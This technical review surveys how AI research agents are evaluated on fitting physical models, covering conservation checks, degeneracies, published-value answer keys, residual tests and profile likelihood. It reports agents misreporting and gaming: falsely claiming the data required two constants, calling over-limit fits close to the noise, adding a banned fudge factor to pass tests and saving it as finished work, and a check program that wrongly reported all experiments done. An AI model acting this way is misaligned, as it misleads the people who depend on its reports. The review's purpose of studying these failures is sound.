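| Expert reading | Convince the magnet's builder that its parts match the real device |

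A run on a simulated device counts as solved if the model passes the conformance and behaviour checks. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the model's error $b$ is unrelated to it, the mean squared residual is $\sigma^2 + b^2$. The limit on the residual therefore allows a model error as large as the noise, which makes it nearly as lenient as Stargazer's limit of 1.5.

### How one constant became two

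A permanent-magnet motor obeys two equations:

$$U = Ri + L\frac{di}{dt} + k_e\,\omega, \qquad \tau = k_t\,i.$$

Here $U$ is the supply voltage, $i$ the current, $R$ and $L$ the resistance and inductance of the circuit, $\omega$ the speed of rotation and $\tau$ the torque. The term $k_e\omega$ is the back-EMF, the voltage that a turning motor generates against its supply. The motor converts electrical power $k_e\omega i$ into mechanical power $\tau\omega$, so

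$$\frac{P_{\rm mech}}{P_{\rm el}} = \frac{k_t\,i\,\omega}{k_e\,\omega\,i} = \frac{k_t}{k_e}.$$

If the conversion between electrical and mechanical power is lossless, conservation of energy requires $k_e = k_t$. The documentation for MathWorks' *Rotational Electromechanical Converter*, a component in commercial simulation software, gives this as the reason for using one constant in both equations. The motor component in the Modelica library also uses one constant for both.

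An agent running Qwen3.8, a small open-weight language model, built the conversion out of separate parts instead and fitted the two constants independently. It got $k_e = 0.614$ and $k_t = 1.158$, although the true value of both is 1.15. Over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the fitted motor turns 31.4 kJ of electrical energy into 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. Yet the device model's residuals were at most 1.03 times the noise on every experiment the agent had received, and the device model passed five more experiments that no agent had seen.

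This is possible because other parameters compensate. The approximate values in the table follow from Frochte and Schmidt's statement that the model's voltage, resistance and inductance are each too low by a factor of about 1.87.

| | True value | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Torque constant $k_t$ | 1.15 | 1.158 |
| Back-EMF constant $k_e$ | 1.15 | 0.614 |
| Battery voltage at the start (V) | 251 | about 134 |
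| Resistance (Ω) | 0.50 | about 0.27 |
| Inductance (mH) | 42 | about 22 |

At a steady current of 11 amperes, the true values give a motor speed of $(251 - 0.50\times 11)/1.15 \approx 213$ radians per second. The agent's values give $(134 - 0.27\times 11)/0.614$, which is also about 213.

The two also agree while the current and speed are changing. Every term in the voltage equation is proportional to $U$, $R$, $L$ or $k_e$, and the torque equation contains none of the four, so dividing them all by the same number leaves the current and speed unchanged. The agents knew the brake torque and had measurements of current and speed, but nothing in their data was in volts. The data therefore determine the torque constant but not the overall size of the voltages.

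More experiments with other brake torques would not remove this degeneracy, because it is exact, like the one between the Hubble constant and the intrinsic brightness of supernovae. One reading of the battery's voltage would remove it, and so would requiring $k_e = k_t$. In the simpler motor task, the agents knew the applied voltage but no torque. With the same mistake there, the data would still have determined $k_e$, but $k_t$, the inertia and the damping could have risen or fallen together without changing the fit.

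The model has nearly the right torque constant, current and speed, so the mechanical energy it predicts is nearly right too, but the electrical energy it predicts is 47% too low. Someone who used the model to choose a battery would buy one with about half the energy needed.

In its report, the agent listed both constants and claimed that the data required them to differ. This is false, because equal constants fit just as well. The parameter layer produced no result for this model because the model had two constants and the true system has one. Comparing the resistance and inductance with their true values would have revealed the error.

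The model did fail conformance, but only because the agent had written its own equation for the battery's charge. Frochte and Schmidt point out that a capacitor from the library would do the same job without changing the equations. The model would then count as solved but still create energy.

### Conservation laws as checks

The power check takes one simulation and needs no true parameter values, so a client can use it on a device without a reference model. Frochte and Schmidt applied it to 68 models, and only this one failed. In 64 of them, the agent had used the library's motor component, which balances the power automatically, so the library rule had already removed most of the opportunities for this error.

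A model with a single constant can pass the check even if the constant is wrong, because the power balances whatever its value. The documentation for OpenModelica's *Spot.AC1 DC.Machines.EMF* notes this for a similar component.

The 1% limit can also be too strict when the two constants come from separate measurements of a real motor. *An Actuator with Magnetic Restoration, Part I* (2023) reports 1.906 and 1.91 for one device, a difference of 0.2%. But *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) reports a torque constant of 0.105 and a back-EMF constant of 0.094, possibly because the motor's voltage did not follow a perfect sine wave. A model that used those two numbers would create 12% extra energy.

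Other fields use similar checks because fitting errors alone can break a conservation law. Electronics engineers fit compact models to the measured or simulated response of circuits that cannot generate power. Even a small fitting error can make such a model generate power and destabilize a larger simulation (Grivet-Talocia, 2017, *A Perturbation Scheme for Passivity Verification and Enforcement of Parameterized Macromodels*). Engineers therefore test for power generation separately and adjust the coefficients until the model no longer generates any.

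Chemists have the same problem with neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) compared a network that calculates forces from an energy, and so conserves it, with a version that predicts the forces directly. On held-out data for inorganic materials, the direct version had a slightly lower force error, 43.6 against 44.0 meV per ångström. But when it was used to simulate moving atoms, the total energy drifted significantly. On a second dataset, of molecules, the direct version's force error was 73% higher, so held-out error does sometimes indicate a problem.

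Fu and colleagues also found that lower test errors went with better predictions of material properties more consistently among networks that conserve energy than among those that don't. A conservation check can therefore make an ordinary error score more informative. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) describes a direct test, which is to move the atoms around a closed path and add up the work the forces do. If the total isn't zero, the forces create or destroy energy.

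A conservation law can also narrow down the answer before fitting starts. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that if a system conserves some quantity, a limited number of observed paths cannot distinguish its equations from all smooth alternatives, because one can always add a term that is zero along those paths. They also show that knowing the law in advance makes the answer unique under certain conditions. The rule $k_e = k_t$ constrains the answer for the drive train in the same way.

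### Two kinds of friction

The passing models of the drive train used at least eight different sets of components. Most of these differences have no physical meaning. For example, some agents represented the motor's rotor and its load as two rotating masses, while others combined them into one. On the other three simulated devices, Frochte and Schmidt found two, five and two sets of components, but only one physical mechanism each. A benchmark that treated every set as a different theory would mainly measure how many ways there are to build the same mechanism from the library's components.

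Two physically different models of friction could explain the drive train's behaviour. In the true system, friction grows in proportion to speed, but some agents used a constant friction torque and still passed. After the motor had started up, the shaft's speed stayed within 15% of its average, so the true friction varied only between about 14 and 17 newton-metres, while the brake applied between 50 and 600. Three solved runs, using language models from three companies, arrived at a constant torque of about 17.4 newton-metres.

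The data were enough to distinguish the two versions, although the behaviour test could not. Frochte and Schmidt fitted both with the same number of free parameters, and chi-squared was about 300 lower for the true one. With noise of known size, that is overwhelming evidence for the true version. But spread over 14,006 residuals, the difference changes the RMS by only about 1%, far too little to affect a test with a limit of $\sqrt2$. Comparing the two models directly would have found the right mechanism, just as comparison with a three-planet model would probably have revealed the missing planet in Stargazer. Direct comparison is riskier on a real device, because small errors elsewhere in the model could easily change the RMS by 1%.

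A different experiment, releasing the brake and cutting the current while the shaft is turning at 41 radians per second, would make the choice between the two friction models easy. Constant friction would stop the shaft after about 12 seconds, whereas with friction proportional to speed it would still be turning at about 15 radians per second at that point, which is 75 times the measurement noise.

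### Changing the device

An engineer can adapt a model built from parts when one of the parts changes. To test this, Frochte and Schmidt increased one parameter, such as the mass of the sled or the inertia of the flywheel, by half in both the device and the delivered models, without refitting anything.

All 39 passing models of the weight and the motor stayed within the limit, but only 6 of the 19 passing models of the sled did. The agents had seen the sled's response to just three levels of force, which did not fully determine the friction law. The spring is too weak to restart a stationary sled within 12 centimetres of its neutral position, so the sled can stop anywhere in that range. A small error in the friction can therefore move the stopping point by many times the noise, which is only 2 millimetres. Of the 13 sled models that exceeded the limit, 11 did so narrowly and in a single experiment.

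For comparison, Frochte and Schmidt fitted a mathematical model of the weight with no physical components. It passed the behaviour test and all five hidden experiments. When the device changed, the model's residuals rose to about 300 times the noise, because nothing in it corresponded directly to the mass or the spring. After they worked out how its coefficients combine into the mass, the spring rate and the damping, the model passed on the changed device too. An engineer can therefore adapt a model that has no physical components, provided someone knows how its coefficients relate to the physical quantities.

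Nobody had measured a changed version of the real magnet, so its builder read seven of the models and judged whether they could be adapted. Two of them behaved so similarly that the builder could not tell them apart by their curves. One, from Claude Opus 5, had pole radii of 5.35 and 11.67 millimetres, close to the measured 4.9 and 11.5. The other, from Kimi K3, left out the outer pole and contained a width of 68 millimetres that matched nothing in the device. The builder would adapt the first to a new design but refit the second. Because only one expert judged only seven models, this result shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

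Giving the agents better information at the start helped more than fitting could. When they received a scale drawing of the magnet, four of the five Opus runs took from it a pole radius within 1% of the measured value.

### Poor fits that agents delivered anyway

Two of the language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, solved each of the four simulated devices in all three runs, so the tasks were within reach of the best agents. Three runs per device is a small sample, however, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% for any one device.

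Across all nine language models, 58 of the 138 runs failed. Eleven broke the conformance rules, two delivered files that still contained the starting values, and six exceeded the limit only on the validation experiment. In the other 39, the device model exceeded the limit on the data the agent had fitted, typically with residuals 3.6 times the noise. All 39 came from language models that had achieved a good fit on another device.

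The agents had the numbers they needed to notice this. In 23 of the 39 runs, the report mentioned a residual above the noise or a limitation of the model. In ten others, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, although by its own figures the fit was above the limit. A client who checks the residuals would catch all of these, but would not catch the motor that creates energy.

Many of the poor fits came from the way agents interpolated the force on the weight or the sled. They received the force as a series of samples, and some of them joined the samples with straight lines, which turned sudden steps into short ramps. On these two devices, 17 of the 22 poor fits involved this mistake, and none of the 38 solved runs did. Fitting then shifted the parameters to compensate for the error. In eight runs with three different language models, the fitted mass of the weight was about 1.05%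 too low, and the residuals on the validation experiment were 12 times the noise. Agreement between agents is weak evidence for a value when they may all have made the same mistake in preparing the data.

Frochte and Schmidt repeated some of these tasks with the limit written into the instructions. The agents solved the task in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. Almost all of the agents compared their residuals with the limit, and none described a fit above it as close to the noise. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because Frochte and Schmidt had chosen combinations of task and language model that usually failed.

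### One right answer or several

Frochte and Schmidt argue that a description and some noisy data usually allow more than one model. A client should therefore accept any model in the set

$$\mathcal G^* = \{\,G : \text{some } \theta \text{ lets } G \text{ pass conformance and behaviour}\,\},$$

where $G$ is the model's structure and $\theta$ its parameter values, and should not insist on one reference structure. Gorinova, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, make the same complaint about programming tests, where comparison with one reference solution penalizes others that are equally valid.

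The argument also applies to some recovery scores in other benchmarks. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) wrote a program that calculates whether any permitted experiment could separate a proposed model's parameters. When they applied it to *DiscoverPhysics*, they found two worlds in which full marks for the explanation depend on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 accurate predictors in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem. Some of the low explanation scores in that benchmark are therefore probably due to the rubric.

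But it is often fair to assume a single right answer. Shetty and Braga-Neto also examined ODEBench, a collection of known equations, and found that the initial data determine the constants in 60 of the 62 systems that have constants. Frochte and Schmidt themselves compare parameters with their true values on the simulated devices. Where the data determine only a combination of parameters, Frochte and Schmidt grade that combination.

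The set of accepted models also depends on how strict the tests are. With a limit of $\sqrt2$, it includes both kinds of friction, although the data strongly favour one. It would also include the motor that creates energy, once someone replaced its battery, so Frochte and Schmidt need the further layers to reject it. An evaluator who accepts several answers should at least confirm that the test rejects wrong ones. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) did this for 100 other Modelica tasks by submitting a valid answer to each test, along with versions that ran but behaved wrongly.

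An evaluation can give credit for more than one answer without dropping the true one. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) reports two scores, one for finding the exact form of the law and one for finding a broader family that contains it. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) grades a proposed mechanism on what it implies under changed conditions that the agent has not seen, so the wording of the explanation does not matter.

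*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) suggests deciding question by question. The evidence settles a question if every model compatible with it gives the same answer. Given the rule $k_e = k_t$, both friction models of the drive train have nearly the same torque constant, so an evaluator can reasonably demand one value. For the friction just before the shaft stops, one model gives almost zero and the other about 17 newton-metres, so an agent that relied only on the $\sqrt2$ limit should report both values.

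## Reports from published data, research software and agents' records

Evaluators can look up the true mass or resistance of a simulated device, but for a real galaxy or crystal they have to compare an agent's answer with something less certain, such as a published estimate, the output of an established program or an earlier human analysis. They can also read the record of what the agent did and judge whether it reasoned well.

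### Published values as an answer key

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, gave four astrophysics problems to CMBAgent, an open-source system in which several language-model agents plan an analysis, write the code and criticize the results. Each problem came with real data, and CMBAgent attempted it five times. For each graded parameter, Rawat and Flek compared the estimate $\hat\theta$ with a published value $\theta_{\rm pub} \pm \sigma_{\rm pub}$:

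$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat\theta - \theta_{\rm pub}|}{3\sigma_{\rm pub}}\right).$$

The parameter recovery score for a task is the average of $r$ over its parameters.

| Data | Main graded parameters | Published value | Agents' estimates | Runs with results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | Dark energy's share of the universe's energy | 0.720 ± 0.020 | 0.722 | 4 of 5 | 0.97 |
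| Rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198 | Mass of its dark matter halo (log, solar masses) | 11.97 ± 0.15 | 10.0 to 12.9 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 |
| Exoplanet masses and radii | Mass above which planets stop growing much in radius (Earth masses) | 127 ± 17 | 118 to 203 | 5 of 5 | 0.73 |
| Galaxies that bend light | Ratio of two estimates of how fast their stars move | 1.019 ± 0.008 | 1.05 | 1 of 5 | 0.00 |

Rawat and Flek do not name the language models used in these runs. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for a separate set of simpler tasks, so the scores may be weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

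The 0.97 shows that the agents could repeat a standard analysis. It is weak evidence that 0.72 is correct, because the published value comes from the same supernova catalogue, Union2.1.

The scores are hard to compare between tasks because each depends on the precision of the published value. The ratio of 1.05 is only 3% too high but scores zero, because the published error is 0.008. In the galaxy task, one run estimated the halo's concentration (how tightly the dark matter gathers toward the centre) at 1.19, which Rawat and Flek call physically impossible. That estimate still scores about 0.07, because the published value is 6.8 with an error of 2.0.

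The exoplanet score has other problems. Rawat and Flek describe three runs in enough detail to recalculate their scores, which are about 0.75, 0.69 and 0.18, for an average of 0.54 instead of 0.73. They set aside another run's estimate, a logarithm of 4.94, because its scale didn't match the others. If the agent used natural logarithms, the estimate is 140 Earth masses, within one standard error of the published value. The agent should have stated its units, but its answer was probably good.

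### A Hubble constant of 69.99

In the supernova task, a representative run also reported a Hubble constant of 69.99 ± 0.34, which supernovae alone cannot determine. This did not lower the score because Rawat and Flek graded only the dark-energy share.

The paper criticizes the agents for adding the Hubble constant to the fit without permission. But the prompt in its appendix asks for a fit with two free parameters, the Hubble constant and the dark-energy share, and for the mean and error of each.

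Rawat and Flek's explanation of the number also needs correcting. They write that the result only reflects the agents' prior, which treated every Hubble constant between 50 and 90 as equally likely. The midpoint of that range is 70, but if the data had added nothing, the error would have been the prior's standard deviation, $40/\sqrt{12} \approx 11.5$, which is 34 times the reported 0.34.

A better explanation is that the number was already in the file. The agents did not receive the measured magnitudes $m$ of the supernovae. They received distance moduli,

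$$\mu = m - M_{\rm SN},$$

and nobody can calculate these without first choosing the intrinsic brightness $M_{\rm SN}$. Choosing the brightness amounts to choosing a Hubble constant, which the fit then returns. The catalogue's makers probably used the conventional value of 70.

The size of the error fits this explanation. Union2.1 has 580 supernovae. If each distance modulus is uncertain by about 0.25 magnitudes, their average is uncertain by about 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.34 in a Hubble constant of 70. Anyone with the file could check this by changing the prior to 60–100. The estimate would move to about 80 if it came from the prior and stay near 70 if it came from the catalogue.

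The agents therefore followed their instructions but wrongly presented the catalogue's assumption as a measurement. The prompt also asked them to comment on the results, so they had an obvious place for a warning. The narrow error bar makes the omission worse, because a reader would take ± 0.34 for a very precise measurement, whereas ± 11.5 would have looked suspicious.

### A made-up number that passed every test

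Research software is easier to check than estimates of a galaxy's properties when an established program already does the same calculation. Rawat and Flek's simpler tasks had reference outputs from CAMB, a standard program for predicting patterns in the cosmic microwave background. In one task, most runs left out a setting and produced values wrong by a factor of about 100,000, an error that comparison with the reference output exposed immediately.

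*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an error that such comparisons missed. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised the coding agent Claude Code over 57 sessions while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent compared the program's nine output curves with those of an established program, CLASS-PT.

For 33 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients while six of the curves were wrong by 8% to 86%. Its design assumed that large-scale motions of matter blur the clustering pattern equally in all directions. Nguyen suggested in general terms that it reconsider the design, but it went on adjusting the coefficients. When Nguyen pointed out that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rewrote the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2% or less.

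Two curves still missed the 1% target. The agent traced the problem to this formula:

$$P(k) = P_{\rm smooth}(k) + e^{-\Sigma^2k^2}\left(1+\Sigma^2k^2\right)P_{\rm ripple}(k).$$

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in how galaxies are distributed. The agent put a multiplier $\alpha$ on the correction $(1+\Sigma^2k^2)$, where $k$ is the spatial frequency and $\Sigma$ sets the amount of blurring. It tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1%. The project's written rules banned fudge factors, but the agent treated $\alpha$ as an ordinary free parameter and saved the change as finished work.

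Nguyen asked what $\alpha$ stood for in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had no derivation and did not appear in CLASS-PT. The real error was that this formula still used the same blurring in every direction. The correct amount is

$$\Sigma^2_{\rm tot}(\mu) = \sigma_v^2\left[(1-\mu^2) + (1+f)^2\mu^2\right] - \sigma_{\rm BAO}^2\,f^2\mu^2(1-\mu^2).$$

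Here $\mu$ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, $f$ is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_{\rm BAO}$ describe the motions of matter. The program already used this expression in a loop over angles for another part of the calculation. Moving the formula into that loop took three lines of code, and all nine curves then passed without any tuned numbers.

No constant could replace the correct expression, because its value varies with direction and redshift. It equals $\sigma_v^2$ across the line of sight ($\mu = 0$) and $(1+f)^2\sigma_v^2$ along it ($\mu = 1$). At the redshift of the main tests, $f$ is about 0.7, so the second value is nearly three times the first. Earlier in cosmic history, $f$ was closer to 1 and the ratio closer to four. A multiplier tuned at one redshift and one set of cosmological parameters cannot account for these changes. Nguyen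 does not report how large the resulting errors would have been.

Nguyen gives two accounts of how the fudge factor was found. In one, the question about its meaning exposed it, and in the other, a test did, because setting $\alpha$ to zero raised some errors above 1%. The test is less convincing, since removing a genuine physical term would also make the fit worse. Tests with other cosmological parameters should have been a better check. Nguyen writes that these ran from the start but did not catch the problem, but elsewhere describes the test suite as checking only one cosmology.

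This is one project with one supervisor, who also wrote the account. The transcripts of the agent's sessions no longer exist, so the record of who solved what relies partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen credits the agent with resolving 10 of 15 issues alone, but the count in the appendix includes the introduction of the fudge factor. Nguyen also concludes that good supervision mattered more than the language model's ability, but the project could not establish this because it didn't compare different models under the same supervision.

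An agent's own checks can fail for a simpler reason, such as an incomplete list of what to check. In an example from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had run, but based it on a schedule that was missing four of them. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews.

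### Rejecting a better fit

*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable case. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed three sets of measurements that human researchers had already interpreted. All three came from colour centres (light-emitting crystal defects) coupled to tiny optical cavities.

In the first dataset, 110 curves showed how the light from a piece of diamond faded after a laser pulse. The agent compared models with one to four emitters. The models with three and four scored higher than the one with two on Bayesian evidence, which rewards fit and penalizes flexibility. But their fitted lifetimes were shorter than the instrument's response time of about 0.37 nanoseconds, so the agent rejected both models as unphysical and chose the one with two emitters. Human analysts had clearly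 identified one emitter and suspected a second.

The better-scoring models may have been fitting the instrument's response. Some of the credit for rejecting them belongs to the human researchers, who had told the agent the response time, advised it to discard the first half nanosecond of each curve, and suggested that there were at most about four optical transitions. The rejection also doesn't prove there are only two emitters. One could refit the three-emitter model with lifetimes restricted to what the instrument can measure and see whether it still scores better, but Kleidermacher and colleagues do not report such a test.

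The second dataset was a single fading curve from a defect in silicon carbide. The agent built 32 models by including or leaving out various physical effects, and nearly all fitted the curve. The best model gave a coupling between the defect and the cavity of 171 ± 1 megahertz. The average across the models that included both of the defect's optical transitions was 173 ± 5 megahertz. The best model's error understated the uncertainty by a factor of about five because it left out the uncertainty from the choice of model.

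All of those models still put the coupling above the threshold for "strong coupling", where light and emitter exchange energy faster than the cavity loses it. By the standard McCormick proposed, the data are enough to establish strong coupling, though not to identify the right model. The agent also tried two descriptions of how the defect's frequency wanders over time. They fitted about equally well, so this measurement does not show which is right.

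The agent overstated its conclusion from the third dataset, in which about ten defects shared one cavity. It concluded that the data did not support any wandering of the defects' frequencies, but it had managed to complete the relevant fits only for a model with three defects. That model left out most of the system, so a result favoring steady frequencies was poor evidence about the real device. Kleidermacher and colleagues themselves criticize the agent's conclusion and consider wandering likely.

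In all three cases, agreement with earlier human work was used in place of a known answer. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the agent could not have read the earlier work. The agent searched the literature before planning each analysis, and Kleidermacher and colleagues do not say whether they blocked its access to the original papers.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Kleidermacher and colleagues also ran the first two analyses 35 times each. The middle half of the estimates for each parameter spanned less than 2% of the median for the diamond data and less than 0.1% for the single defect in silicon carbide. Claude Fable 5 gave similarly consistent results. The main exception was the weaker emitter in the diamond, whose estimates tended to fall into two groups.

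Every repeat used the same research plan and the same set of programs, so a mistake in either would have affected them all. When the agent wrote 30 new plans for each experiment, the choices varied more. The average overlap between two plans' lists of candidate models was 0.64 for the diamond and 0.84 for the silicon carbide, where 1 means identical lists. Kleidermacher and colleagues did not carry out all these plans, so the effect of the differences on the final parameters is unknown.

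Five CMBAgent runs on NGC 3198 started from the same prompt and data, yet their estimates of the halo mass differed by up to a factor of about 800. One run gave the logarithm of the mass as 12.90 with an error of about 0.06, while the five estimates of the logarithm covered a range of 2.9.

Rawat and Flek attribute the failures to a degeneracy between the halo's mass and its concentration, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If every run had used the same model and prior and had sampled the possibilities properly, each would have found the same range of masses, however wide. Some runs must therefore have used a different model or prior, or sampled poorly. They may have differed in the mass they assigned to the galaxy's stars, since the prompt does not specify how much mass to assign to a given amount of starlight, and any mass not assigned to the stars is assigned to the halo.

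Comparing the five runs would have revealed the problem even without a published value to check against. Repeating runs did not help with the Hubble constant, because every run used the same catalogue.

### Evidence that agents appear to ignore

Reading an agent's record could in principle reveal errors that don't show in its final answer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems such as identifying molecules, inferring hidden circuits and simulating materials. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now old language models.

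For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement and so on, then linked steps that depended on each other. In 68% of these records, the agent collected evidence and did not use it. In 26%, the agent changed a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it. Several independent tests supported the same hypothesis in only 7%.

In one example, an agent trying to identify a molecule retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. It then guessed structures one by one without using the list.

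A record appears to count towards the 68% if it contains even one unused result, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent used each result with a probability of 95%, a run with 22 results would have a 68% chance of counting. The labelling rules also treated every message returned by a tool as evidence, including routine ones.

The results support this concern, since they show that a high rate of unused evidence is not a reliable sign of bad science. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, tended to make the most tool calls and left evidence unused in 81% of records, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was 82% on tasks with a well-defined procedure, where agents did best, and 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse.

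The labelling method probably also counted some results as unused when the agent had used them. Claude was told to omit a link if it was unsure, and it read the records in windows of 20 messages, so it could not connect a result with a use much later in the run. Human experts agreed with 96% of its labels in a check of 25 records, but it is easier to confirm the links Claude drew than to notice the ones it left out. The paper's figures also conflict in places. For example, one passage in the appendix says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 4% of records, while the detailed table gives 41%.

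The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to abandon it. An agent may also revise its beliefs without recording the change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. A protocol that required it to record each belief and the evidence for it produced a full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and revision. The records therefore depend partly on the required format.

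Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes avoids much of this ambiguity. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for the official answer from their biology data, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the question could not be decided from the data, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the official answer. So even when an agent's record mentions a problem, the problem may not have affected its conclusion.

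### Missing controls

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents had run specific tests. For each of 40 published studies from ten fields, agents received the data and a general goal, but not the conclusions. A language model, GLM-5.1, graded every claim in the final reports on 29 items. Agents got credit only for tests they had run, except on a few items about future experiments. Four agent programs made 724 claims in total. The table shows the range of the programs' average scores in four areas.

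| What the judge looked for | Share of available points (%) |
|---|---|
| Traceable, reproducible evidence for the claim | 78–81 |
| Controls, such as a simple baseline, data with no signal or a rival explanation | 11–16 |
| Robustness, such as error estimates and results from other methods or samples | 9–14 |
| Confirmation on independent data | 0–0.4 |

In one chemistry task, the data contained sharp spikes that could pass for a new physical effect but can also be produced by the method of interpolating between measurements. Repeating the analysis with a different interpolation method would help distinguish the two explanations. Yang and colleagues use this task to illustrate why controls matter, but they report only its overall scores, not how many agents mistook the spikes for a physical effect.

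All four programs used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off, and each attempted every task once. Their similar scores therefore mainly reflect how that model performs without extended reasoning. The score for independent data is near zero partly because some tasks supplied only a single block of data. The averages include every claim in a report, so a report with a well-tested main result can score poorly if the agent adds several minor observations.

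Nobody has yet compared the judge's grades with those of human experts. Yang and colleagues also give no scores for the 40 original studies, so it is unclear how far the agents fall short of published human research.

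## Checks that test whether a fit means what it claims

Yang and colleagues found that agents seldom ran controls, although many useful controls for a fitted model take only a few extra fits. Some work on any dataset, including measurements of a real star or crystal. Others require a known correct answer, so an evaluator has to run them on simulated data.

### Are the residuals noise?

The simplest check compares chi-squared with the range that noise alone would produce. It doesn't require knowing the true parameters, and it detects a model that misses part of the signal. The right range is hard to determine for a nonlinear model because nobody can reliably count its degrees of freedom. Andrae and colleagues conclude that one should not use reduced chi-squared for such models. An analyst can avoid the counting by generating a few hundred noisy datasets from the fitted model, fitting each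 one in the same way, and seeing where the real chi-squared falls among the simulated values. The model's flexibility then lowers the simulated values as much as the real one. The comparison still requires correct error bars.

Andrae and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of the residuals with the distribution that noise alone would give, as they did for GJ 581. A clear difference rules the model out. If there isn't one, they write, either the model is true or there are too few measurements to show that it's false. A degeneracy could also explain the lack of a clear difference, since it leaves the residuals unchanged.

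A distribution also ignores the order of the residuals. Shuffling the residuals of the machine with friction, for example, would hide their pattern without changing the distribution. A simple test for such patterns is the correlation between neighbouring residuals:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} r_i\,r_{i+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}.$$

For independent noise, $\rho$ is close to 0, with a scatter of about $1/\sqrt N$. If the model has a smooth error of typical size $b$ on top of noise of size $\sigma$, $\rho$ is about $b^2/(\sigma^2+b^2)$.

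Suppose an agent misses a planet with a semi-amplitude of 1.5 metres per second in 75 velocities with noise of 1 metre per second. Stargazer's limit on the RMS would accept this fit, but $b^2$ is about 1.1, so $\rho$ is about 0.53, more than four times its expected scatter of 0.12. The test works even if a fitted jitter term has grown to account for the planet's signal, because $\rho$ does not depend on the error bars. It requires the planet's period to be long compared with the gaps between observations. For shorter periods, the analyst should search the residuals for a periodic signal.

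Patterned residuals can come from a planet missing from the model or from starspots, which produce noise that is similar from one night to the next. Some missing physics leaves no pattern in the residuals.

### Did the search find the best fit?

An optimizer can stop at a local optimum, a set of parameter values that fits better than nearby values but worse than some set farther away. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend repeating the fit from many random starting points and plotting the best likelihood found so far against the number of starts. When the curve levels off, the search has probably found the best fit. A parameter that ends up at the limit of its allowed range is often a warning sign.

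Repeating the fit from different starting points can also reveal a degeneracy. If the fits reach the same likelihood with different parameters, the data don't determine those parameters. If they reach different likelihoods, some of them are stuck in local optima.

The curve can level off before the search finds the right optimum. In a planet search, each local optimum covers a range of frequencies roughly equal to one divided by the length of the observations. With 300 days of data and periods between 2 and 300 days, there are about 150 local optima. Ten starts at random frequencies would miss the right one about 94% of the time, and reducing that risk to 5% would take about 450 starts. A systematic scan over all frequencies is much safer.

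Once the search has found the best fit, the analyst can test practical identifiability by refitting with one parameter held at a series of values, as described earlier. The resulting curve is called the profile likelihood:

$$\chi^2_{\rm PL}(\theta_i) = \min_{\theta_j,\ j\neq i}\chi^2(\theta).$$

A flat curve means no amount of similar data would determine the parameter. If the curve rises on one side but stays low on the other, the data give only a lower or an upper limit.

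Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, tried this on a model of how a signalling protein moves into a cell's nucleus. Four of its seven parameters had flat profiles because the instrument measured protein only in arbitrary units, so the data did not fix the absolute amount. They could also see which parameters compensated for each other by recording how the others changed along each profile. Determining any one of the four would make all four structurally identifiable.

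A fifth parameter, the rate at which the protein enters the nucleus, had a lower limit but no upper one. The usual formula for error bars, which uses only the curvature at the best fit, had given an upper limit of about four times the best estimate. A single extra curve would have shown that an agent reporting the formula's result was badly overconfident.

Profiling the battery voltage and the back-EMF constant would also have shown the degeneracy in Frochte and Schmidt's electric drive model, which created energy, because both curves are flat. The same mistake can be found with less work by checking the energy balance, but only when a conservation law applies.

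The profile likelihood assumes that the model is right. The straight-line model of the machine with friction gives a narrow profile around the wrong efficiency. The profile for a planet's eccentricity can likewise be narrow in a one-planet model but nearly flat in a model that allows a second planet at half the period.

### An agent that calculates what its data can determine

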